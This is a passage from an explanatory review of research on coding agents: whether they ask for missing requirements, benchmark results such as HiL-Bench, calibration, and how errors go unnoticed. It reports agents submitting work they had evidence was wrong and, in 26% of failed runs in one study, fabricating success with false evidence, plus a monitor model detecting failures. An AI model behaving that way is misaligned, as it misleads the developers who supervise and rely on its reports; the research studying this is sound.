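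GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67% of the tasks completed, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Two of the weaker models also ran without a client and with the complete requirements:

| Model | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking helped a great deal here, but the agents stopped too soon. When they chose to end the conversation, they had fully uncovered an average of only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements, depending on the model. They understood most of what they heard, wrongly describing a requirement only 3% to 6% of the time when the client had fully explained it.

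GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash did much worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded, completing 26% and 13% of the tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused old assumptions with new answers. These results support settling the requirements first, at least when weaker models build software from scratch. Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents asked many questions while working and still did well, but they were repairing existing code, and one of them was dedicated to finding gaps.

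### Artificial gaps and obliging users

Most of these tests use artificial gaps that may not resemble the ones developers leave. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a question, so they take a complete description, remove something and see whether the agent asks for it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real reports that were vague to begin with, and found that the real reports contained more code snippets, error messages and half-finished thoughts. An agent may notice that a summary is incomplete because it contains so little, whereas a request that lacks only the delivery rate looks complete. ClarifyCodeBench comes closer to that second case because it removes small details, and GPT-5.5 asked about only 15% of the gaps there when prompted directly.

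For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o make three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without the goal, one without a technical constraint, and one with a vague word in place of a precise one. To check how realistic these gaps were, they had two experts rate 50 of the results for naturalness. The results scored 4.12 out of 5, against 4.25 for real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The sample is small, and people probably explain more to strangers on a forum than to an agent that can see their code.

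GPT-4o solved 9% of the ambiguous problems and 89% of the clarified ones, a gap that mostly reflects how much information the researchers had removed. ClarEval also instructed all eleven agents to seek clarification, and every task needed it, so an agent lost nothing by always asking. Their first replies covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarifying. Agents did far worse on ClarifyCodeBench, where they had to decide whether to ask. This again suggests that deciding whether to ask is harder for them than writing a good question.

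Simulated users are more helpful than real ones because they reply at once, however many questions they get, and usually have the answer. But their replies can mislead. In ClarifyCodeBench, if a model's question covers something the two annotators did not anticipate, the simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity on that point. A sensible question can therefore be counted as needless and also get a wrong answer, so the true precision of these methods may be higher than their scores suggest.

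In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those, or roughly 7% of all replies, were wrong. A real client has no such checker and may change their mind. The benchmark fixes every requirement before the agent starts, but in the Upwork conversations behind it, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

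Only ClarifyGPT allows a direct comparison between simulated users and people. GPT-4 solved 78.7% of the exercises with simulated answers and 80.8% with human ones, so using simulated users did not inflate the method's score. But both kinds of user had seen the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how a busy developer would answer.

CONTRA's developers also took 40 real changes from six Python projects, gave Claude Code the original change descriptions as instructions, and had a second model review the results. The agent's own report and the review together listed 262 decisions that a developer might want to check, and 116 of them appeared only in the review. In a separate demonstration, the agent added support for Brotli, a compression format, to a popular Python library as requested. The format needed a newer version of another package than the library required, but the request didn't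 cover what should happen to users with the older version. The review took place after the coding, and the projects' developers were not asked which decisions they would have wanted to hear about.

### Gaps that the project can fill

An agent is often right not to ask. In Edwards and Schuster's test, the agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% of the tasks from stripped-down reports, more than three-quarters as many as it solved from the full ones. It could run the code, reproduce the error and see how similar functions behaved. The summaries in Ambig-SWE also left out the names of the files to change, but an agent can find those by searching. Claude Sonnet 4 got them from the user on only 12% of tasks, compared with about 30% for Deepseek-v2 and Llama.

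A coding agent can fill other gaps from general knowledge or past conversations. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a task about two-digit years in which Qwen 3 Coder used its knowledge of internet and operating-system standards to guess correctly what the report had left out. Because these projects are public, the model may have seen the original report in training, in which case its success is weak evidence of how well it would guess in a private project. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests whether coding assistants can use the same user's earlier sessions to settle an ambiguity instead of asking again.

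CONTRA's results also suggest that many of the questions it added made little difference. With GPT-5.5 it asked about 37% of the gaps, more than double the 15% for direct prompting, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. A large gain in recall on a benchmark can therefore save a developer very little trouble. Some guesses were probably right anyway, and some programs may have failed for unrelated reasons.

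An agent building new software has much less code to search and few earlier decisions to show it how a feature should fit in. Without a client, the two models in SWE-Clar completed only 5% or 6% of the tasks, compared with more than 70% when they had the complete requirements. The tests explain part of that difference. The missing details included how to start the program and what form its output should take, and a program that gets these wrong can fail the tests even if it otherwise works well.

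Even in an old project, the code shows what developers decided before, which may differ from what they want now. A search can also turn up a plausible wrong answer, such as the shop's flat rate for returned parcels. Other gaps appear only once the work is under way, and the benchmark HiL-Bench tests for these.

Searching is least helpful when the instruction leaves unclear which system to change, since the project may contain several plausible candidates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in deploying and running software, and varied how clear the instructions were. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong system. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour, although under the p × L > c rule an agent should be quickest to ask in those cases.

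## Noticing missing information during the work and asking for it

Some gaps do not show up in the request. Suppose the shop's developer remembers the delivery rate this time and writes, "If the delivery service doesn't respond, charge £4.95." When the agent opens the checkout code, it finds that the same service also prices overseas parcels, which usually cost £15 or more, and that nothing in the project gives a fallback rate for them. The agent could not have asked about this before opening the code, because it did not know that the shop sold abroad.

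*RepoMAS* (2026) gives examples of coding tasks in which running the program or reading the project's structure reveals requirements that the request never stated. When the RepoMAS system, which consists of several cooperating agents, discovers a new requirement, it records an issue, then revises and reruns only the affected part of the work. Its 270 test tasks contain requirements that an agent can work out from the context or discover as it works. The overseas rate is harder because an agent can discover the question by reading the code but can get the answer only from the developer.

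### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that waits for gaps to appear may ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers left information out of tasks and then supplied it at a chosen point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. They used 84 task variants from three benchmarks and more than 6,000 runs. When the missing information concerned the goal, agents that got it at the start reached 78% on pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three independent attempts. After the first 10% of the run, the same information barely helped. Information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. Past the midpoint, getting any answer left agents worse off than never asking.

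The overseas rate resembles an input, since the agent can change that one number at almost any point. If the developer had instead wanted the checkout to hold overseas orders until the service recovered, the agent would have to rebuild part of its code.

An agent can read the code, then ask its questions, then start writing, because reading doesn't commit it to anything. In SWE-Clar, two weaker models did better when they asked all their questions before coding, and the agents could inspect the client's files before asking. Some gaps will still appear later, and Li and colleagues suggest that agents update their list of requirements, plan and checks whenever a new answer changes an old assumption.

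Agents also seem to notice some kinds of gap more readily than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares tasks with missing information to tasks with ambiguous information, and estimates how much agents would gain if they got the information they request. Success would rise by about 15 percentage points for gaps in the goal and 8 points for gaps in the context. For gaps in the constraints, the rules an agent has to follow, compliance would rise by only 4.5 points. Even with answers, agents with a missing constraint would succeed 34 points less often than agents with an ambiguous one, almost the same difference as without answers.

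This is probably because an ambiguous rule appears in the request, while a missing rule leaves nothing there to ask about. A missing goal is much easier to spot. If agents got answers to their questions, those that lacked a goal would go from 12.5 points behind those with an ambiguous goal to 5 points ahead.

### How HiL-Bench works

To measure whether agents notice gaps during the work, researchers need tasks whose gaps appear only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), presents 300 such tasks. Scale AI supplies data and tests to AI developers. Half the tasks are software jobs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and half are from BIRD, which asks for database queries in SQL. The researchers picked tasks that leading models already did well, and experts then edited the descriptions, code or databases to create 1,131 blockers, three to five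 per task.

| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must find "overcrowded" schools, but nothing defines the term |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query covers the platform's "early days", which could be almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A query asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric |

Contradictions are more common in the software half, where they make up 31% of blockers. In one task, the agent must show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw and also preserve every rating that applies.

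Every blocker had to meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, prevent correct completion and have a single exact answer. The agent must not be able to guess the answer or find it by trying every possibility, which excludes common defaults such as three retries. The answer must not appear in, or follow from, anything the agent can see. Resolving one blocker must not reveal another. The blocker must also arise from the existing task, so the experts could not invent a requirement no reasonable engineer would think of.

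The researchers also tested each task with and without the answers, and discarded any that agents passed at least 5% of the time without them or that no model passed at least 85% of the time with all of them. To check that the blockers surface during the work, they ran an agent that could not explore. The share of blockers it found fell from 61% to 11%, so finding most of them depended on exploring first.

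All models in the original test ran in SWE-agent with the same step limit. The instructions tell the agent that it can reach a knowledgeable person through a tool called ask_human(), and that it should do so when it can't resolve something from the material. The "person" is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a list of the task's blockers and their answers. If a question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

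This makes the test repeatable, but the tool is stricter than most colleagues. It rejects broad questions, answers at most one blocker at a time, and treats a sensible question about anything outside the list as irrelevant. When the researchers compared the judge with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers would get all four answers on the first try only about 69% of the time, and would otherwise have to rephrase the rejected questions.

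### Scoring the questions

An agent could find most blockers by asking about everything. The benchmark's main measure of question quality, Ask-F1, therefore combines recall with precision. With P for precision and R for recall,

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which address a different blocker each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

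Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although they rarely matter equally to a developer. In the spring 2026 results, GPT-5.3 Codex had 56% precision and 18% recall, while GLM-5.1 had 23% and 42%. Their Ask-F1 scores were nearly the same, at 28% and 30%. But for every 100 blockers, GPT-5.3 Codex would ask about 32 questions and miss 82 blockers, while GLM-5.1 would ask about 183 questions and miss 58. If each question took five minutes and each missed blocker took two hours, GLM-5.1's extra questions would take about 12.5 hours and save 48 hours.

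### Results from spring 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original test, solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. These are all pass@3 scores. The table shows how Opus 4.6 and five other models did when they could ask.

| Model | Software: solved | Software: recall | Software: precision | Database: solved | Database: recall | Database: precision |
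|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 55% | 43% | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 35% | 27% | 39% | 63% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 35% | 26% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 36% | 48% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 27% | 52% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2% | 24% | 57% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

The scores are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to solve it. If an agent finds each of four blockers with 61% probability, independently of the others, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and does so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on database tasks. The same calculation for software tasks, with 35% recall and an average of 3.55 blockers, gives about 7%, compared with the actual 9.4%. So missed blockers alone could account for most of Opus 4.6's failures.

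Most models did better on database tasks than on software tasks. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, attributes this to what models already know. Models have seen a lot of ordinary software, so they can fill a gap with a common pattern without noticing that anything was missing. They have no usual definition of an overcrowded school, so they can more easily notice when a database task doesn't provide one. GPT-5.5 was an exception and solved more software tasks than database tasks.

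### How the agents failed

The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 records of failed runs by type of mistake. They checked random samples by hand while they developed the categories, but the percentages still depend on the model's judgement. The patterns of mistakes differed by model family.

GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. In one database task, the notes said that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but GPT-5.4 matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and ran its query. In another, it had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Being able to ask questions made little difference for these models because they rarely noticed anything to ask about. They asked fewer than two questions per task on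 average, although each task had at least three blockers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions, 6.6 per database task, but Elfeki and colleagues found many of them too vague to get the answer. The questions still helped. Without the tool for asking them, Gemini had 50 database failures in which it misused tools, and in 28 of those it explored without ever running the necessary query. With the tool, those numbers fell to 17 and 3.

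Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that stated outright that a task was infeasible, but it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues use "alignment failures" for runs in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. They report that when Claude had no way to ask for information, it recognised it was stuck and submitted anyway in only nine of 20 such failures on database tasks (45%). When it had a tool for asking, it recognised it was stuck and submitted anyway in eight of 20. Those eight cases are more worrying for a supervisor, because Claude could ask and still submitted work it had reason to think was wrong.

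Other models did something similar without saying so. In about 12 of its 34 alignment failures with the question tool available, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a database answer despite evidence that the answer was wrong. Gemini did so in about 11 of 35. No model declared a software task infeasible. Agents submitted code after seeing their tests fail, and GPT-5.3 Codex resubmitted several times even after a prompt to reconsider.

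### The leaderboard in December

By 5 December 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard were much higher. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. Scale Labs gives margins of error of about four to six points for most entries, so the top few models are hard to separate statistically.

The leaderboard's score column has no label, but the numbers fit pass@3. GPT-5.4 has 9.7, which is close to the 9% it scored on pass@3 in the spring and far from its 34% on Ask-F1. The commentary on the same page still describes the April results and names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%.

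Opus 4.6 itself now stands at 38.3, and several other old models have also risen:

| Model | Spring 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | – | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 35.3 |
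| Kimi K2.6 | 15 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 4.3 |

Four models gained between 11 and 15 points while three hardly changed, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. A longer step limit would produce roughly this pattern. Claude and Gemini often failed on database tasks because they kept exploring and never ran the query, so extra steps would help them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex worked quickly from wrong beliefs and would gain little. Scale Labs doubled the step limit on a separate benchmark, *SWE Atlas*, from 250 to 500 for newer models in July 2026.

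A more lenient judge could have had a similar effect, since it would mostly help models that ask many questions. The instructions may also have changed, and agents can be very sensitive to them. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) raised Codex's score on HiL-Bench tasks from 7% to 53% by customising its instructions and question tool.

Comparing December's best score with April's best exaggerates the improvement. The difference is about 56 points, but Muse Wonder leads Opus 4.6 by only 41 points on the current leaderboard. Even that lead is a fair measure only if Scale ran both models under the same conditions, and the labels show different reasoning settings, such as "medium" and "max", for some models.

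A 41-point lead is still very large. When it can ask for missing information, Muse Wonder now solves about as many tasks as Opus 4.6 did in the spring with all the information provided, roughly 80% across the two halves. But newer versions are not always better, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, slightly below both 4.6 and 4.7.

### From the leaderboard to everyday work

Developers usually run an agent once, but pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If every task were equally hard, an agent that solved about 41% of tasks per attempt would reach 79.7% on pass@3. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the closer the single-attempt rate comes to 79.7%. A developer who ran three attempts would also have to work out which one was right.

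The leaderboard does not include recall or precision for the newer models, but working backwards through the earlier calculation gives a rough guess at recall. An agent that solves 41% of tasks on each attempt, with an average of 3.77 blockers per task, would need to find each blocker about 79% of the time. That figure would be higher if coding errors caused some of the failures, and could be much lower if the agent tends to find either all of a task's blockers or none.

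Recall of 79% in everyday work would make developers' work noticeably easier. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, about 11% of the tasks the agent didn't flag would contain errors, compared with 21% at 35% recall.

HiL-Bench gives agents more encouragement to ask than most work does. Its instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available, and every task contains at least three blockers. An agent that always assumes something is missing will always be right, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would avoid asking a developer unnecessary questions when a request is complete. ClarifyCodeBench gives less encouragement and leaves smaller gaps in the information. GPT-5.5's recall there was only 15% with direct prompting, compared with 53% on HiL-Bench.

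Needless questions also barely lower an agent's leaderboard score. Ask-F1 penalises them, but pass@3 does not, and an agent that asks an irrelevant question loses only a step. Some of the new models may have risen by asking far more questions, which a developer supervising several agents would notice immediately.

Training on test tasks could also explain part of the rise, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Muse Wonder's score corresponds to 239 solved tasks. Even if it solved all 200 public tasks because it had seen them before, it solved at least 39 of the 100 private ones. That is well above the 24% that Opus 4.6 scored in April, but about the same as its current 38.3%. In the worst case, Muse Wonder's whole lead over Opus 4.6 could come from familiarity with the public tasks. There is no evidence that this happened, and separate scores for the private tasks would settle the question.

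SWE-Clar, from October 2026, offers a check because it tested several models from the same generation. GPT-6 Astra scored 67% on SWE-Clar, close to its 65.3 on HiL-Bench. But GLM-5.3 Flash completed only 39% of the SWE-Clar tasks, even though it scored 56.3 on HiL-Bench, the same as Claude Fable 5. All nine models in SWE-Clar stopped asking questions long before they knew the full requirements. Li and colleagues set no limit on questions, so the models apparently judged that they knew enough.

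## Whether an agent can tell that it may be wrong

An agent cannot escalate an error it does not notice. If the agent in the online shop finds the flat rate for returned parcels and mistakes it for the missing delivery rate, it sees no reason to ask the developer, because its work appears complete. The p × L > c rule doesn't help here, because it depends on p, the chance that a guess is wrong, and the agent usually has only its own estimate of that chance.

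### Calibration and the threshold for asking

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. When it says it is 70% sure, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. An overconfident agent is right less often than its stated confidence implies. The table compares two made-up agents using the earlier example, in which a question takes five minutes, a wrong guess wastes two hours, and the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 96% sure.

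| Stated confidence | Calibrated agent is right | Overconfident agent is right | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 80% | Guess |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | Ask |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | Ask |

When the overconfident agent is 99% sure, it estimates that a guess will waste 1.2 minutes on average, but its guesses waste 24. Even its surest guesses are wrong 20% of the time, and asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 4%, so the only safe threshold the developer can set is one that makes the agent ask about everything.

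Overconfidence does less harm if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A developer who knew that an agent's "99%" meant 97% and its "90%" meant 60% could still tell the safe guesses from the risky ones. Researchers measure how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures with AUROC, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and no correction to the agent's numbers can then make them useful for deciding when it should ask for help.

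Models can apply a threshold sensibly and still choose badly if they overestimate their chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of being able to do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after its failures and roughly broke even.

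### Estimates before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict success on longer jobs. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to about four files. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw only the request and the existing code. During the work, it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. The table shows the average estimates.

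| Model | Tasks solved | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Before starting work, Gemini was almost certain it would succeed on nearly every task, so a confidence threshold could not have separated likely successes from likely failures. Confidence fell during the work, and three quarters of the way through, Claude was too pessimistic. But confidence fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, and average confidence in the two groups never differed by more than five percentage points. A developer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that were going to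 succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

The estimates made after the work separated successes from failures little better than chance, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The estimates made beforehand scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to luck. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking code change reassures the reviewer. In one task, on a web browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a setting. It gave 82% after seeing the finished code, which failed.

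Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. On a task for the Open Library website, an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results. The change did fail. On average, however, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for correct and incorrect work. That brings the average estimate closer to the truth but does not help the developer choose which changes to check. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for incorrect work, though again the sample was too small to be sure. The bug-hunting reviews also cost more than twice as much.

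The reviewers in this experiment could read code but not run it, so they had less information than a working agent usually has. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agents themselves after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found falling confidence. The difference may be because the tasks were easier, or because the agents were judging work they were still doing. Most of the OpenAI models, however, got somewhat better at telling successes from failures as they worked.

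An agent can't work out what to ask from its estimated chance of success alone, even if the estimate is good. The chance may be 40% because the request leaves something out, or just because the bug is hard, and the developer's answer would help only in the first case.

### Agents that repeat the same mistake

Since an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, a developer might run the agent several times and see whether the results agree. ClarifyGPT similarly compares several programs to find ambiguities. But agreement can also come from a shared misreading. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, and 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the tasks, all five of its fixes failed.

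Those failed fixes were much more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. Mehta takes this as a sign that the agent misread the problem the same way each time. The comparison overstates the evidence for that, because any two fixes for the same bug are likely to touch the same code. Still, a developer who trusted GPT-5 because it finished every run would have had no warning on any of the 19.

Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a fix in only 70% of runs. Mehta credits it with failing honestly, but it probably did not recognise its own limits. On every task where it never submitted anything, it had been repeating the same commands, and in most of those cases it had nearly reached the 250-step limit.

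Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. All four models changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Asking agents to explain the bug before editing barely changed their success rates on the original tasks. GPT-5's rate went from 44% to 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 65%. An agent that misunderstands a bug will presumably explain its misunderstanding and then act on it.

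Some tasks also look easier than they are. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes 12 tasks that all 19 agents in the study failed, although each needs changes to ten lines or fewer and human annotators expected it to take less than an hour. The best agent found the right file each time, so it had good reason to think it was on the right track. Across 9,374 runs, agents that gathered more context before editing and checked more afterwards succeeded more often on the same tasks.

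### How an error stays hidden

An agent may fail to notice an error because nothing has gone visibly wrong yet. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how errors develop on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people checked them against the full record and made the final decisions.

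For each failed run, the researchers marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These came at median steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The agent often had little time to correct itself. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

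In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes the program git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without an error message, and since a successful move also prints nothing, the agent assumed it was in the right place. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder and could no longer recover. It then wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository, and git reported that the folder wasn't one. This was 21 steps after the mistake and 17 steps after the point of no recovery.

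"No recovery" here means only that the agent never recovered. It could presumably have moved the files even at step 23. But a developer watching the screen would have seen it steadily writing web pages, and the agent had no reason to ask a question. Checking its current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

False premises like this one were the largest cause of decisive errors:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
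|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Lacking necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable plan but carrying it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the computer environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
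| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues group five of these causes, which account for 57.9% of failures, as cases where the agent already had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the message "sudo: not found", which means that the program for running commands with administrator rights is not installed. The agent next ran a command that tried to create a folder without sudo and then used sudo for another task. The only error was again about sudo, so the folder had apparently been created, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. It could have checked whether the folder existed without asking anyone. So the agent could fix many of these errors with a quick check, and a question would only interrupt the developer.

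### Whether agents respond to warning signs

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones before the point of no recovery. Some of that difference probably arises because the first visible signal in a failed run often came too late. The difference still suggests that many agents received a warning and carried on.

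After recovery became impossible, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, they spent most of their remaining steps (a median of 21) repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted work. Others repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. Many of these agents had misdiagnosed what was wrong, which is related to but different from persisting at an obstacle they already knew about.

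In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success, claiming results with false evidence. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, so it was usually a response to failure, not its cause. A run can therefore go from an unnoticed error to a false report without the agent ever asking the supervisor a question.

The models in the study date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of the 21 combinations of model and harness passed 45% of the tasks. The five causes that involve misused information formed the largest group in all 21 combinations, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures, so the pattern isn't specific to one model or harness. Newer agents fail much less often. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 64% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of tasks, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial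 Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. But nobody has repeated the step-by-step analysis to see whether newer agents' remaining errors stay hidden for as long.

### What an outside monitor can see

If agents missed their errors only because they were committed to their own plans, a separate observer should catch many more. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any of those it monitored. It read the opening parts of 300 failed and 300 successful runs, cut off at various points. Without knowing the outcome, it judged whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery.

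The monitor caught 18.2% of the failures when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. About 82% of its warnings were correct, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible.

An observer can also have difficulty noticing when a command fails silently, because it looks much the same to them as to the agent that ran it. The human annotators could identify the decisive error because they knew that the run had failed and could read it to the end.

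Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most when it needed a standard to compare the work against. Its detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of environmental obstacles, which usually show up in the agent's behaviour, rose only from 38% to 42%. Like Taylor's assistant, a monitoring agent needs to know the standard that the work has to meet.

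### Better estimates from a record of past results

Newer models give better estimates, at least on shorter work. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then asked how confident they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence was off by 50 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. AUROC was 0.70, 0.83 and 0.79 respectively.

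These scores are far higher than those Kaddour and colleagues found. Better models can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored higher despite being older than the models in that study. The tasks were also easier, and the models apparently wrote each fix in a single call, so errors couldn't build up over a long run. On AppWorld, where agents carry out multi-step errands in simulated apps and failed runs often look successful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.70.

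Zhang and colleagues then gave each model a record of its past tasks, with its stated confidence, whether it succeeded, and a short lesson from each. When the model finishes a new task, the system finds the 50 most similar past tasks with about the same stated confidence and calculates how often the model succeeded. It also shows the model these cases, prompts it for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on a type of task it gets right 60% of the time, the record lowers the estimate.

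This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on AppWorld from 0.70 to 0.88 but barely changed it on SWE-bench Verified. The estimates can also help decide which tasks to escalate. Holding back the 10% of AppWorld tasks on which Gemini 3.5 Flash was least confident raised its success rate on the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%.

The record has to come from an independent source. When the models graded their own past work, the estimates were worse than with no grades, because the models marked their confident mistakes as successes. A separate model's grades worked fairly well even though about 9% of them were wrong. For a coding agent, this means someone has to find the errors first. If the shop never notices the wrong delivery rate, that task will go into the record as a success, which will make the agent more confident the next time it guesses.

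Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that a small model, rewarded for matching its confidence to its results in text-based games, learned to predict early on which tasks it would fail. It did not learn to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to accept a given piece of work.

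### Guessing at facts

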